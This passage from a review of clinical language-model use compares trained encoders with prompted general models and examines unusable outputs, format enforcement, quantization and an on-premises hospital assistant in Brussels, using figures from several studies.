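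For finding the sentences, the best BERT model had an F1 of 0.866 and GPT-5.2 had 0.813. The paper nevertheless concludes that GPT-5.2 did better, because it compares GPT-5.2's average over the two classes, 0.895, with a figure of 0.668 for BERT. That figure is probably BERT's average over the seven categories, which the paper also gives as 0.668. It can't be BERT's average over the two classes, because BERT would then have an F1 of only 0.47 on sentences that need no action. BERT made so few errors on the rarer class that it must have scored about 0.98 on these, which makes its two-class average about 0.92.

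BERT's lead was larger on the categories, where the best BERT model averaged 0.66 across the seven scores and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.57. The gap was widest on medication changes, where BERT scored 0.67 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.41.

Some of this lead reflects the annotators' habits, which BERT could learn from its training notes but the prompted models couldn't. The annotators had automatically labelled every sentence under "Discharge instructions" as an instruction to the patient. When a model also labelled an order to stop taking Lasix as a medication change, the scoring often counted that as an error. In one medication list, they labelled the antibiotics but not the aspirin.

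But some of GPT-5.2's errors were not disputes over labels. Dalmia and colleagues found that general models often missed actions that a sentence only implied. For example, a note that a patient had started warfarin, with a target range for the blood test, implies that someone must keep testing the blood, but the models often treated it as a description of past care. The team also sent the notes in batches of 15 sentences, which sometimes separated a medication list from its heading.

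### How many training labels are enough

The number of labels that makes training worthwhile varies, and the available comparisons involve different tasks. Ojemann and colleagues trained an encoder on increasing numbers of epilepsy notes. With up to 140 labelled notes, the encoder did worse than the prompted Llama 2, and it did significantly better only with 420 or more. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets* (2025), small models trained on 200 labelled texts overtook larger prompted ones on a classification task. They needed about 300 to match the largest open model at finding medical terms.

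Trained encoders probably need more labelled reports to outperform stronger language models. Weng and colleagues' encoders needed more than 840 to significantly outperform GPT-5.3 Chat. But detecting negation in radiology reports is fairly easy, so a good prompt leaves little room for improvement. Training may help with fewer labelled reports when the right answer depends on local rules.

Other studies instead measure when extra labels stop helping. In the London study, they stopped helping at about 1,400 reports. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that 600 discharge notes gave at least 95% of the accuracy reached with 10,000 for all ten diagnoses tested. But these were common diagnoses, such as high blood pressure and diabetes. For a disease found in 2% of notes, 600 random notes would include about 12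 cases. The labels were also billing diagnoses, so the results may differ for labels that clinicians assign by reading the text.

Better training methods can reduce the need for labels. In *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*, Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues (2024) sorted paragraphs of German doctors' letters into nine kinds of section. With 20 labelled examples of each kind, ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.6% accuracy. When they instead presented the task as filling in a missing word, the way encoders are first trained, a small model adapted to medical text reached 79.1%.

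### New questions and new hospitals

The main argument against training a model is that every new question needs new labels. At Kaiser Permanente, adding one field would mean going back through many of the 5,170 heart reports that a cardiologist had labelled.

Trained models can also lose accuracy on notes by different writers. Ojemann and colleagues trained their encoder on notes by epilepsy specialists, and its accuracy fell from 84% on those notes to 67% on notes by other neurologists. Llama 2 did about equally well on both sets and beat the encoder on the second, with 76%. The problem was milder for *ChestPheNoT* (2026), a system for chest radiology reports. Its trained 3-billion-parameter model beat a prompted Llama 3.3 70B by 11.2 F1 points at classifying the status of findings in reports like those it was trained on, but the two were about level on reports from another source.

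But a prompt developed at one hospital can also lose accuracy at another. All six general models in the London study did worse at Guy's and St Thomas' than at King's, where the team had written the prompt. They lost between 2 and 7 points, compared with 1.5 for the encoders adapted to both hospitals. Some trained models transfer well between hospitals. When Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on readmissions at a Boston hospital, the version fine-tuned in New York had an AUC about one point lower than the version fine-tuned on Boston data.

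A hospital can also fine-tune a general model instead of an encoder. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, trained LLaMA models and BERT on the same labelled notes. On notes from the Texas clinics that supplied most of the training data, the largest LLaMA 3 model had an F1 of 0.932 for finding problems, tests and treatments, and BERT had 0.921. On notes from hospitals not included in the training data, LLaMA had 0.872 and BERT had 0.798. The larger model therefore had little advantage where labels were plentiful, but a considerable one at a new hospital.

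But BERT processed the test notes 5 to 28 times faster than the LLaMA models. At the rates Hu and colleagues measured on the unfamiliar notes, a million notes would take BERT about 19 days on one graphics processor, and the largest LLaMA 3 model more than a year on two processors.

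## Forty-six models at the US National Institutes of Health: answers that could not be used

A hospital that has labelled enough notes to test a model must also decide how to score a note when the model returns no usable answer. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, compared 46 models at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). One model's F1 was either 58.7% or 5.4%, depending on how the team counted the questions the model failed to answer.

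### Half a million questions

The team used 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital and 200 discharge notes from a hospital in Boston. They asked 46 models whether each patient had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes, depression or lymphoma. Each prompt covered one note and one condition, which made 46 × 29 × 380 = 506,920 questions. The team instructed the models to end with yes or no, but some didn't, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high converted each reply into a yes, a no or a missing answer.

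Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, at 72.5%, and Qwen 2 72B reached 72.4%. Among the commercial models, the better of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions reached 72.2% and GPT-4o reached 70.7%, so the best open-weight models were level with the commercial ones. Nearly all the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

It is also hard to tell how good 72% is. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston ones, under a senior radiologist's supervision. No two people labelled the same note, so there is no inter-rater agreement to compare with the models' scores. The prompt didn't explain how to label an illness the patient had only in the past.

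### What dropping the missing answers does

The models left 20,204 questions, or 3.99%, without a usable answer. Some replies were empty, some were refusals set off by content filters, and o3-mini-high could not find a yes or no in others. Four models accounted for roughly 86% of the missing answers. The first-generation Qwen 14B gave no usable answer to 65.0% of its questions, and three Llama 2 models failed on about 31% each. The other 42 models each failed on less than 2.8%.

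The length of the notes probably explains much of this. Three notes were too long for GPT-4, which accounts for 87 of its 94 missing answers. The Llama 2 models can process only 4,096 tokens, and all three failed about equally often, although the largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Mukherjee and colleagues left missing answers out of their main results, which makes a model look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 notes describe pneumonia, and that a model gives no usable answer for the 50 longest. Ten of the other 50 notes describe pneumonia. The model identifies nine of them and wrongly reports pneumonia in one other note.

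| Treatment of the 50 unusable outputs | Found | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Counted as "no pneumonia recorded" | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Counted as mistakes | 9 | 41 | 11 | 0.26 |

A researcher who used this model would find nine of the 20 patients, which is hard to guess from an F1 of 0.90.

The NIH team also recalculated F1 scores with every missing answer counted as a mistake. Qwen 14B's F1 fell from 58.7% to 5.4%, and Llama 2 70B's fell from 54.3% to 22.5%. For the 42 models that nearly always answered, the median drop was 0.6 points.

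The 5.4% is a worst case because it counts a missing answer about a healthy patient as a false alarm, whereas in a real database the field would just stay empty. The published figures allow a rough estimate of Qwen 14B's score if missing answers are left empty. The right answer was yes for 1,666 of each model's 11,020 questions, and the confidence intervals imply that Qwen 14B answered about 400 of these and got a little over 210 right. Its recall would then be about 13% and its F1 about 21%. By the same estimate, it gave no usable answer to about 76% of the questions whose answer was yes and 63% of the others, so the dropped questions were not a random sample.

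A published score should therefore come with the number of unusable outputs and their causes. The main score should cover every note in the test, under a counting rule that the team chose beforehand. A second score for the usable answers alone helps a hospital whose staff will read the notes the model failed on. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health Notes*, also advise deciding in advance whether to exclude missing answers or count them as errors.

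### Repairing a reply after the model has written it

Preventing bad replies is easier than repairing them. In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, a 2025 study of clinical transcripts, small open-weight models produced output with parsing problems 10–20% of the time when given only instructions, and 1–4% of the time when the prompt also included examples. Gemma 2 2B's invalid JSON on the Dutch tasks suggests that very small models are best avoided. There are several ways to repair the failures that remain.

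**Retrying** means asking the model again, much as llm_extractinator did on the Dutch tasks. In *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to find unexpected but important findings in lung cancer scan reports. On the first attempt, the model always chose the most probable next token. If the reply wasn't valid JSON, the team reran the model up to five more times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, since without it the model would normally have repeated the same broken reply. If every attempt failed, they counted the answer as wrong.

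Retrying worked on a report from another London hospital on which the first method had failed. It may also work on plant-health texts. *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction* found that 12 of Qwen3's 825 replies remained unreadable after simple corrections, but that every document got at least one readable reply in five runs.

Each retry requires another run of the model, and heavy load on a hospital's own server can itself cause format failures. Retrying can't help when a note is too long. It also stops at the first reply in the right format, even if the content is wrong.

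**Schema validation** uses an ordinary program to check a reply. Saha and Edgcomb advise having the program find the field it needs, compare it with the schema, correct harmless differences and flag whatever it still can't read. Changing "YES" to "yes" is harmless, but changing "Simple Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia" alters the diagnosis. The check takes almost no computing, but someone has to deal with the flagged notes, and a wrong value passes if the schema permits it.

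Some corrections can hide a failure. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, asked models to list every medical term in sentences from Japanese case reports. When a reply reached its length limit, their program kept the complete entries and closed the list where possible. This is reasonable in an experiment that scores the lost entries as missed, but in a hospital database the shortened list would look complete. Raising the limit from 900 tokens to 2,600 or 4,096 increased the fine-tuned models' F1 by 0.052 to 0.085, so the losses were considerable.

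**A second model**, such as o3-mini-high in the NIH study, can interpret replies that no simple program could. This requires another model call for each reply, or about half a million calls in that study. If the second model runs on an outside service, any patient details in the replies also leave the hospital.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared o3-mini-high's readings with those of three other models and found high agreement. They did not check the readings by hand on a large scale, so a phrase that misled all four models could have gone unnoticed. Even a perfect reading only establishes what the first model answered, so a wrong answer is still wrong after it has been put into a usable format.

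### Blocking tokens while the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents format errors instead of repairing them. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding software sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero, then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

In this example, the note says "consider pneumonia" and the schema permits "possible", "present" and "absent". The model has written the field name and is about to write the status. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

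| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| query | 0.40 | 0 |
| possible | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| present | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| absent | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0 |

Without the constraint, the most probable reply is "query", which the database would reject. The constraint makes "possible" the most probable reply, which is correct. The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.55, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.55.

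Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking can't make the correct answer less probable if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because blocking divides the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. But the division also raises the probability of wrong answers that the schema permits.

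If the schema permitted only "present" and "absent", the same calculation would give them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The model would then probably record a definite pneumonia, turning an unusable output into a silent error. Including a value such as "unclear" or "not stated" gives the model a valid alternative, although the model may not use it.

Constrained decoding needs software that can control which tokens the model chooses, and it adds some computation at every step. A reply can still reach its length limit before the closing bracket.

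When the answer is one of a few labels, a model can score each label instead of writing an answer. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Clef-Flash, which reads a description of symptoms and a list of 24 diseases. It calculates a score for each disease, converts the scores into probabilities and returns them all at once. The output can't be malformed, and a hospital can choose how high a probability must be before it acts.

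The output can still be wrong. Clef-Flash classified 65.0% of 240 test descriptions correctly before fine-tuning and 95.4% afterwards, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 98.8%. Its probabilities did not reliably signal errors. When Ahmed removed the mention of silvery scales from a description of psoriasis, the model's answer changed from psoriasis, with a probability over 99.99%, to impetigo, with a probability of 99.59%. The method works only for a closed list of answers, so it can't copy a tumour size or list a patient's drugs.

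### Whether forcing a format lowers accuracy

Many developers worry that requiring a model to produce brackets and field names will make it interpret the note less accurately. The evidence is mixed, partly because asking for a format in the prompt differs from enforcing it by blocking tokens that would break it.

Just asking for a particular output format made some older models perform worse. *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes* (del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores, 2025) tested how well models found diseases, symptoms and procedures in 90 clinical cases. Mixtral 8x7B's F1 for spotting these terms was 0.595 when the prompt specified no format, 0.531 when it asked for three simple lists, and 0.321 when it asked for more complex JSON.

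Han and colleagues' study is the most relevant test of enforcing a format because it used clinical text and kept the prompt the same. Blocking tokens had almost no effect on accuracy in seven models, changing F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. The best F1 from instructions alone was still only 0.337, compared with about 0.84 for trained encoders. Han and colleagues treated two other models separately because these write out their reasoning before answering, and constraining the whole reply also restricted the reasoning.

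Results outside medicine vary much more:

- Nguyen and colleagues tested open-weight models on mathematics and letter puzzles. With the same prompt and the same expected format, constrained decoding generally did at least as well as free writing. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to unequal prompts and formats.
- In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Merely asking for JSON had a much smaller effect, from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7.
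- *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constraints raised one weak model from 0% to 75%, but cut Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. Hermes recovered to 100% after repairs.
- On auction catalogues, *Lot Machine* (2026) found a small gain for most models. Compressed models on local computers produced no valid JSON at all without constraints.

The large losses are consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the reasoning before the answer stays the same. A constraint applied from the first token can change that reasoning or leave no room for it. One solution is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) describes another, which is to put a free-text "reason" field of up to 600 characters before the label.

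A hospital can measure the effect on its own model by running the model on its labelled notes with and without the constraint. The schema's design needs the same kind of test, because in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), a shortened schema helped a smaller model but made a larger one worse.

### Headings and codes that do not exist

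A reply in valid JSON may still contain a value that isn't on the permitted list. In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) gave four models clinical notes and a list of section headings, such as "social history", and asked for the right heading for each line.

| Model | Lines with an invented heading, general hospital notes | Obstetric notes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.21% | 17.64% |
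| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.92% | 2.15% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.31% | 3.31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.50% | 0.09% |

Mistral invented 433 different headings for the general notes. Many were sensible, such as "substance abuse", which the permitted list covers under "social history". But a program that searched for "social history" would have missed those lines.

The team asked GPT-4o to replace each invented heading with the closest permitted one. They sent it only the headings, so no patient details left their machines. For Llama 3.3 70B on the general notes, the replacements raised macro F1, which gives every heading equal weight, from 0.23 to 0.48. Karacan and colleagues take such gains as evidence that invented headings were a major source of error.

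Most of that gain seems to come from averaging over fewer headings. The list had 51 permitted headings, and Llama had produced 57 others, each with an F1 of zero. Adding 57 zeros to an average of 0.48 over 51 headings lowers it to 0.23. Weighted F1, which gives common headings more weight, was 0.64 both before and after the repair. The replacement made the output valid, but hardly any more lines had the right heading. Constrained decoding would also have prevented the invented headings, with the same limitation.

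Language models used to be notorious for getting medical codes wrong. Abdelgadir, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *AI integration in nephrology*, describe a study from that year in which models were given the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code for only 33.9% of descriptions in the current American system of diagnosis codes, and some of the codes the models produced did not exist.

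Those failures came from asking models to recall codes. Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, first ran a search for each of 437 Brazilian clinical expressions and put the resulting codes in the prompt. Most of the 33 models they tested invented almost no codes.

Much of the performance came from the search. Taking its first result gave an F1 of 0.804, compared with 0.874 for the best model. The models tended to choose a code when they should have chosen none, although the prompt allowed an empty answer. In about half of the wrong selections that the team analysed, the search results contained no suitable code. Looking up the chosen code easily catches an invented one, but not a real code for the wrong condition.

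### Correct in form and wrong in content

The smallest Qwen 1.5 model in the NIH study, with 0.5 billion parameters, almost always gave a usable answer. Its recall was 100.0% and its precision was 15.1%, exactly the share of questions whose correct answer was yes, because it answered yes to practically every question. A format check would not have detected this.

Llama 3.3 70B did far better, but its recall of 75.6% and precision of 69.7% still imply that it missed about 400 conditions and wrongly reported about 550 in 11,020 questions. These errors far outnumber its missing answers.

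One way to look for silent errors is to make the model quote its evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues checked by computer whether the passages the models quoted were in the notes. A hospital could build such a check into its pipeline.

1. The schema requires a word-for-word quotation with every positive answer.
2. The program removes unimportant differences, such as extra spaces, from the quotation and the note.
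3. It searches the note for the quotation and flags the answer if there is no match.
4. A person reads a sample of the matched quotations in their context and judges whether they support the answers.

Barlow and colleagues show why step 2 is necessary. Their model often copied a sentence correctly but left out the number in front of it, so an exact comparison would have failed. They removed spaces, punctuation and numbers from both ends of each sentence before comparing. A hospital should be more careful about removing numbers, since a number at the end of a sentence may be a measurement.

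The search takes very little computation and catches invented evidence, such as the passages that FLAN-T5 made up about veterans with cancer. But it can't show whether a real quotation supports the answer. For example, a model given the text "consider pneumonia, no fever, father had diabetes" might record that the patient has diabetes, quoting "had diabetes" as evidence. The JSON is valid, the schema permits every value, and the quotation is in the note, so only someone who reads the preceding word, "father", will notice the mistake.

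Quotations are even less help with omissions, because a condition that the model overlooked has no quotation to check.

### Right once and right every time

Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model each question once. A single answer doesn't show whether the model would give the same one again, or whether a small change in the question would alter it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 18 recent models and 544 questions that are easy for most people. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

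The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries, four for each variant in a group. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

Small error rates add up in the same way when a pipeline fills in many fields. If a model fills in each of 16 fields correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, 61% of patients (0.97¹⁶) will have an error-free record. The best models in the exam did better than this because their errors clustered on certain questions.

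The exam is not a clinical test. Misreading images led to 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only questions, the nine best models were consistently right on 83% to 97% of the groups.

Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and cut-off replies as failures and reported their effect separately. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. But across all 18 models, 95% of failures were wrong answers, so perfect formatting would have prevented very few failures.

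Asking a model the same question several times can expose some of these errors, because its answers may differ. On average, though, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and repeating those questions would not have exposed the errors.

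## Running a general model on a European hospital's own servers

A hospital that wants its staff to use a general model every day has to decide where the model runs, how it accesses the notes and who maintains it. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, on its own server and has built it into its patient record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the design and reports that 1,028 people used the assistant in its first five months of general use. This is good evidence that a hospital can run such a system and that staff will use it, but it provides very little evidence about accuracy, because the team didn't measure how often the answers were right.

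### How the assistant answers a question

The assistant is a chat window inside Epic, the commercial record system the hospital has used since 2020. A doctor can open a patient's record and ask the assistant about earlier heart scans.

1. Epic issues an access token for that doctor and that patient, so the assistant can read only what the doctor could already open.
2. The assistant collects basic facts from the structured fields, such as age, allergies, chronic conditions and medications. It includes the date of each clinical entry, so that the model can recognise old information.
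3. It adds up to 20 notes and reports from the hospital, stopping at 50,000 characters.
4. If the doctor has switched on the other sources, it can also fetch the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other care providers in Brussels, or search hospital guidelines and medical literature.
5. The model writes an answer, and the window lists the documents the assistant consulted, with links to them.

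Looking up text and adding it to the prompt in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can't use anything the assistant failed to fetch. During the pilot, doctors complained that answers left out pathology results, and in one case the team traced the omission to the connection with Epic, which had not indexed those results correctly. A better model would have left them out too, and it would also miss a diagnosis that appears only in a twenty-first document.

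### Where patient data may go

Patient notes stay on the hospital's network. The team copied the medical literature onto the hospital's servers too, because a search on an outside website could reveal details of a patient. The hospital's own guidelines are in Microsoft's cloud, but they contain no patient data, and the assistant reaches them through a secured gateway. A hospital that copies this design should check that the search queries it sends to the cloud contain no patient details.

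The team still had considerable legal work to do even though the notes stayed in the building. They completed a data protection impact assessment and notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was an in-house medical device. European rules let a hospital build such a device for its own use if it meets the requirements for safety, performance and quality management. Griot and colleagues place the assistant in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The work also involved the hospital's medical leadership, lawyers, security staff and a network of doctors who help colleagues with Epic. A small hospital may have more trouble finding these people than getting a server.

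### From 28 doctors to 1,028 users

The pilot lasted a month and involved 28 senior doctors from nine specialties. Griot and colleagues report that 18 of them used the assistant daily and that five gave up after trying it. "Daily" seems loose, because the doctors had 482 conversations in total. At the reported average of 2.32 a day for active users, that would cover only about 12 days for each of the 18.

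The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations, or about 15 each. More than half of these users (561) came back at least once a week after their first conversation. The paper's abstract describes them as more than half of clinicians, which is a much stronger claim because it would also count clinicians who never tried the assistant.

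About 37% of the conversations began with a request for specific information, 27% with a request for a summary and 21% with a request to draft a note. Another 11% asked for help with a clinical decision. Qwen3-235B itself sorted the conversations by their first message and title, so the figures don't reflect any later change of subject.

Griot and colleagues did not measure clinical outcomes or time saved, which they said would need a controlled study. They also did not compare a sample of answers with the records. Continued use suggests that staff found the assistant helpful, but they may have missed mistakes in its answers.

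### Why ratings are a poor way to find errors

Staff could rate each answer and explain their rating. In the pilot, doctors rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the general launch, staff gave 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues think the pilot doctors gave more feedback because they were volunteers who knew they were being studied.

The 90 positive and 100 negative ratings from routine use cannot be turned into an error rate, because they don't reliably show whether an answer was correct. One doctor gave a thumbs-up to an answer that said both procedures in an eye operation were on the same muscle, although the letter in the record described surgery on two different muscles. Some thumbs-down ratings had nothing to do with medical content, such as a complaint that no response had come after three minutes.

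A more basic problem is that a feedback button will mostly miss silent errors. A doctor who already knows the patient may spot a wrong answer, but one who asks because they don't know will see only a plausible reply.

Griot and colleagues suggest sampling conversations at random, or having a second model flag suspicious answers. Random sampling seems manageable. Checking two conversations a day against the patient's record would have covered about 300 in five months. If none contained a serious error, the hospital could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all conversations did.

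### What a count of errors found in Finland

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* tested 14 open-weight models on 1,664 questions about breast cancer, using the records of 183 patients and computers with no outside connection. The records contained only information relevant to breast cancer, which made them short enough for most of the models to read whole, so the researchers didn't need a retrieval step like the one in Brussels.

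Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 95.3% of answers correct. An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and judged that 15 were right, 15 contained harmless errors and 48 (2.9% of all the model's answers) contained clinically significant errors.

The true error rate in ordinary use would probably be higher. The oncologist did not review all the answers the grader had passed, so some errors may not have been counted. The test also left out many of the harder questions, where the record is ambiguous but a doctor in a clinic would still need an answer. One oncologist had labelled the records twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% of labels that differed between the two rounds.

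The researchers also asked every question in a second wording with the same meaning. For 16 questions, Llama answered one wording correctly and made a clinically significant error on the other, so someone who asked only once could have received the error without seeing the conflicting answer.

If the Brussels assistant made such errors in 2.9% of its answers, nearly 600 of its replies to 20,225 messages would contain one. This is not an estimate for Brussels, because the model, language and questions were all different, but it shows that 100 negative ratings can establish little about how often the assistant made such errors.

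### Memory, compression and speed

The Brussels server has eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors and cost $400,000, which Griot and colleagues admit is too much for most hospitals. The assistant needs only a small part of its capacity, and the server also handles automated coding, model training and research. Staff sent the assistant an average of 127 messages a day. The server can process about two requests a second, so a day's messages would take it about a minute, or a few minutes if each message requires several calls to the model.

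A hospital needs such a large server mainly for its memory, because the graphics processors have to hold the whole model as well as the text it is processing. Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB, not counting the text. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as Builtjes and colleagues' models were, it needs about 35 GB.

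The Finnish team measured what this does to accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Peak memory at 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% | 148 GB | 54 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% | 148 GB | 54 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 94.8% | 11.2% | 81.3% | 148 GB | 54 GB |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 62 GB | 21 GB |
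| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 72 GB | 36 GB |

The 8-bit results for the three largest models are strange, because eight bits preserve more of the original values than four. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the compression software handled those models. The Brussels team also runs Qwen3-235B at eight bits, but in a different number format, so it won't necessarily have the same problem. A hospital has to test the compressed version it will use, because the full model may score far higher.

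Qwen3 30B is the most encouraging model in the table. At four bits it needs 21 GB of memory, so it would fit comfortably on a single 48 GB graphics card. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* reports using one such card at a university hospital. Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for smaller models costs under $50,000, although they did not try a smaller model with their own doctors.

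Qwen3 30B was also fast. Without compression, it answered every question within 9 seconds, while the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models took up to 20 seconds and DeepSeek-R1 70B, which writes out its reasoning first, took up to 153. A wait of two and a half minutes doesn't matter when a program extracts data overnight, but few doctors will accept it during a consultation.

Very small models are not worth the saving in hardware, at least for giving advice. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, Buhr, Seifen and colleagues (2025) ran three models on an ordinary laptop and asked for a diagnosis and treatment for 30 ear, nose and throat patients. Specialists judged the models' recommendations potentially hazardous in 32% to 54% of ratings, compared with 1% for the treating doctors. The raters could nearly always tell which answers came from a model, which may have made them harsher,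 but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The models date from 2024, and the results may not apply to newer ones or to easier tasks, such as finding a fact in a note.

### Fifty questions in one request

A hospital can also reduce computation by asking several questions in one prompt. The NIH team in the previous section sent each note to each model 29 times, once for every condition. Sending each note once with all 29 questions would have given the models much less text to process.

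If a note has n tokens, each question and its answer together have q tokens, and there are k questions, the saving is roughly

k(n + q) / (n + kq)

For a note of 2,400 tokens and 100 tokens per question and answer, asking 50 questions in separate requests uses 125,000 tokens. Asking them all in one request uses 7,400, about 17 times fewer. Grouping ten questions per request already uses about 7 times fewer, so most of the reduction comes well before all 50 are grouped together.

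Klang, Apakama and colleagues (2024), in *A strategy for cost-effective large language model use at health system-scale*, tested how many notes and questions a hospital could combine in one request. They ran more than 300,000 experiments with ten models and real patient data, measuring accuracy and whether the output had the required format. Performance got worse as the requests grew, but Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo held up best. After the team dealt with correctable failures, these two models could handle up to 50 tasks at a time, which cut costs by as much as 17-fold. With very long prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's performance deteriorated beyond 50 tasks.

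Performance sometimes dropped unpredictably under heavy loads instead of declining gradually, according to *Study Identifies Strategy for AI Cost-Efficiency in Health Care Settings*, an account of the research by Mount Sinai, the New York health system that conducted it. Relying on a limit is therefore risky, because a pipeline may work well on most notes and then fail badly on a long one.

Grouping questions can also put answers in the wrong fields. If a model returns a plain list of 49 answers to 50 questions, every answer after the missing one may be misplaced. A schema that names each field prevents this and makes an omission easy to detect. But if one reply is unreadable, the hospital loses 50 answers instead of one, and any format repair described earlier has to recover all 50.

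The limit of 50 questions per request applies to models from 2024, and Mount Sinai's researchers planned to repeat the work with newer ones. A hospital can find its own limit by testing a model on its labelled notes with one, ten and fifty questions per request. It may not need to group questions, because server software can now store its processing of a note and reuse it for the next question, provided the note comes first in the prompt. This saves much of the computation that grouping would save, while keeping the answers separate.

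### Who maintains the prompt

The Brussels team writes the standing instructions, but doctors can type whatever they like below them. Radiotherapy staff soon worked out prompts that found information faster and shared them informally. Nobody has tested those prompts against labelled notes, and Agarwal and colleagues found that even small changes in phrasing can lower accuracy. A hospital that stores a model's answers as data needs one tested prompt for each task and a named person authorised to change it.

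Some hospitals leave prompt writing to their supplier. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summarising tool that UC San Diego Health set up with Epic. The tool used one fixed prompt for every summary. A fixed prompt saves work, but hospitals can't add local explanations to it, such as the one Schipper and colleagues added for "N+ V−", the Dutch doctors' shorthand for nausea without vomiting.

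The San Diego tool was also limited to 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary combined. One of the Finnish team's models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama adapted to Finnish, had the same token limit. It answered 92.6% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of the records and 6.2% on the longest quarter, where many records didn't fit.

### When the model changes

The San Diego tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, although the evaluation appeared in January 2026. A newer model would very probably improve the summaries. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, Llama 3 70B extracted eleven items from pathology reports with over 97% accuracy, about as well as GPT-4 and better than Llama 2. But some fields may not improve even if the average does, and a prompt written for the old model may not suit the new one.

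The Finnish study tested Llama 3.1 and its newer version, Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters. At full size, their accuracy was almost the same. Compressed to four bits, Llama 3.1 scored 92.1% and Llama 3.3 only 84.6%, a difference of about 125 wrong answers in 1,664 questions. A hospital that ran Llama 3.1 in compressed form and upgraded to Llama 3.3 based on the published scores would have made its system considerably less accurate.

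When the models chose from a fixed list of answers, the probabilities Llama 3.1 assigned to its choices averaged about 12 percentage points below its accuracy, while Llama 3.3's averaged about 4 points above. If a hospital had staff check every answer with a probability below 90%, upgrading from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 would leave them far fewer answers to check, even though the model would be wrong about as often as before.

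A change of model can also distort research. If the old model finds 80% of patients with a disease and the new one finds 90%, the number of recorded cases will rise by 12.5% on the day of the switch, even though the patients haven't changed. Researchers can allow for this only if the database records which model and prompt produced each value. Otherwise the hospital has to run the new model over the old notes.

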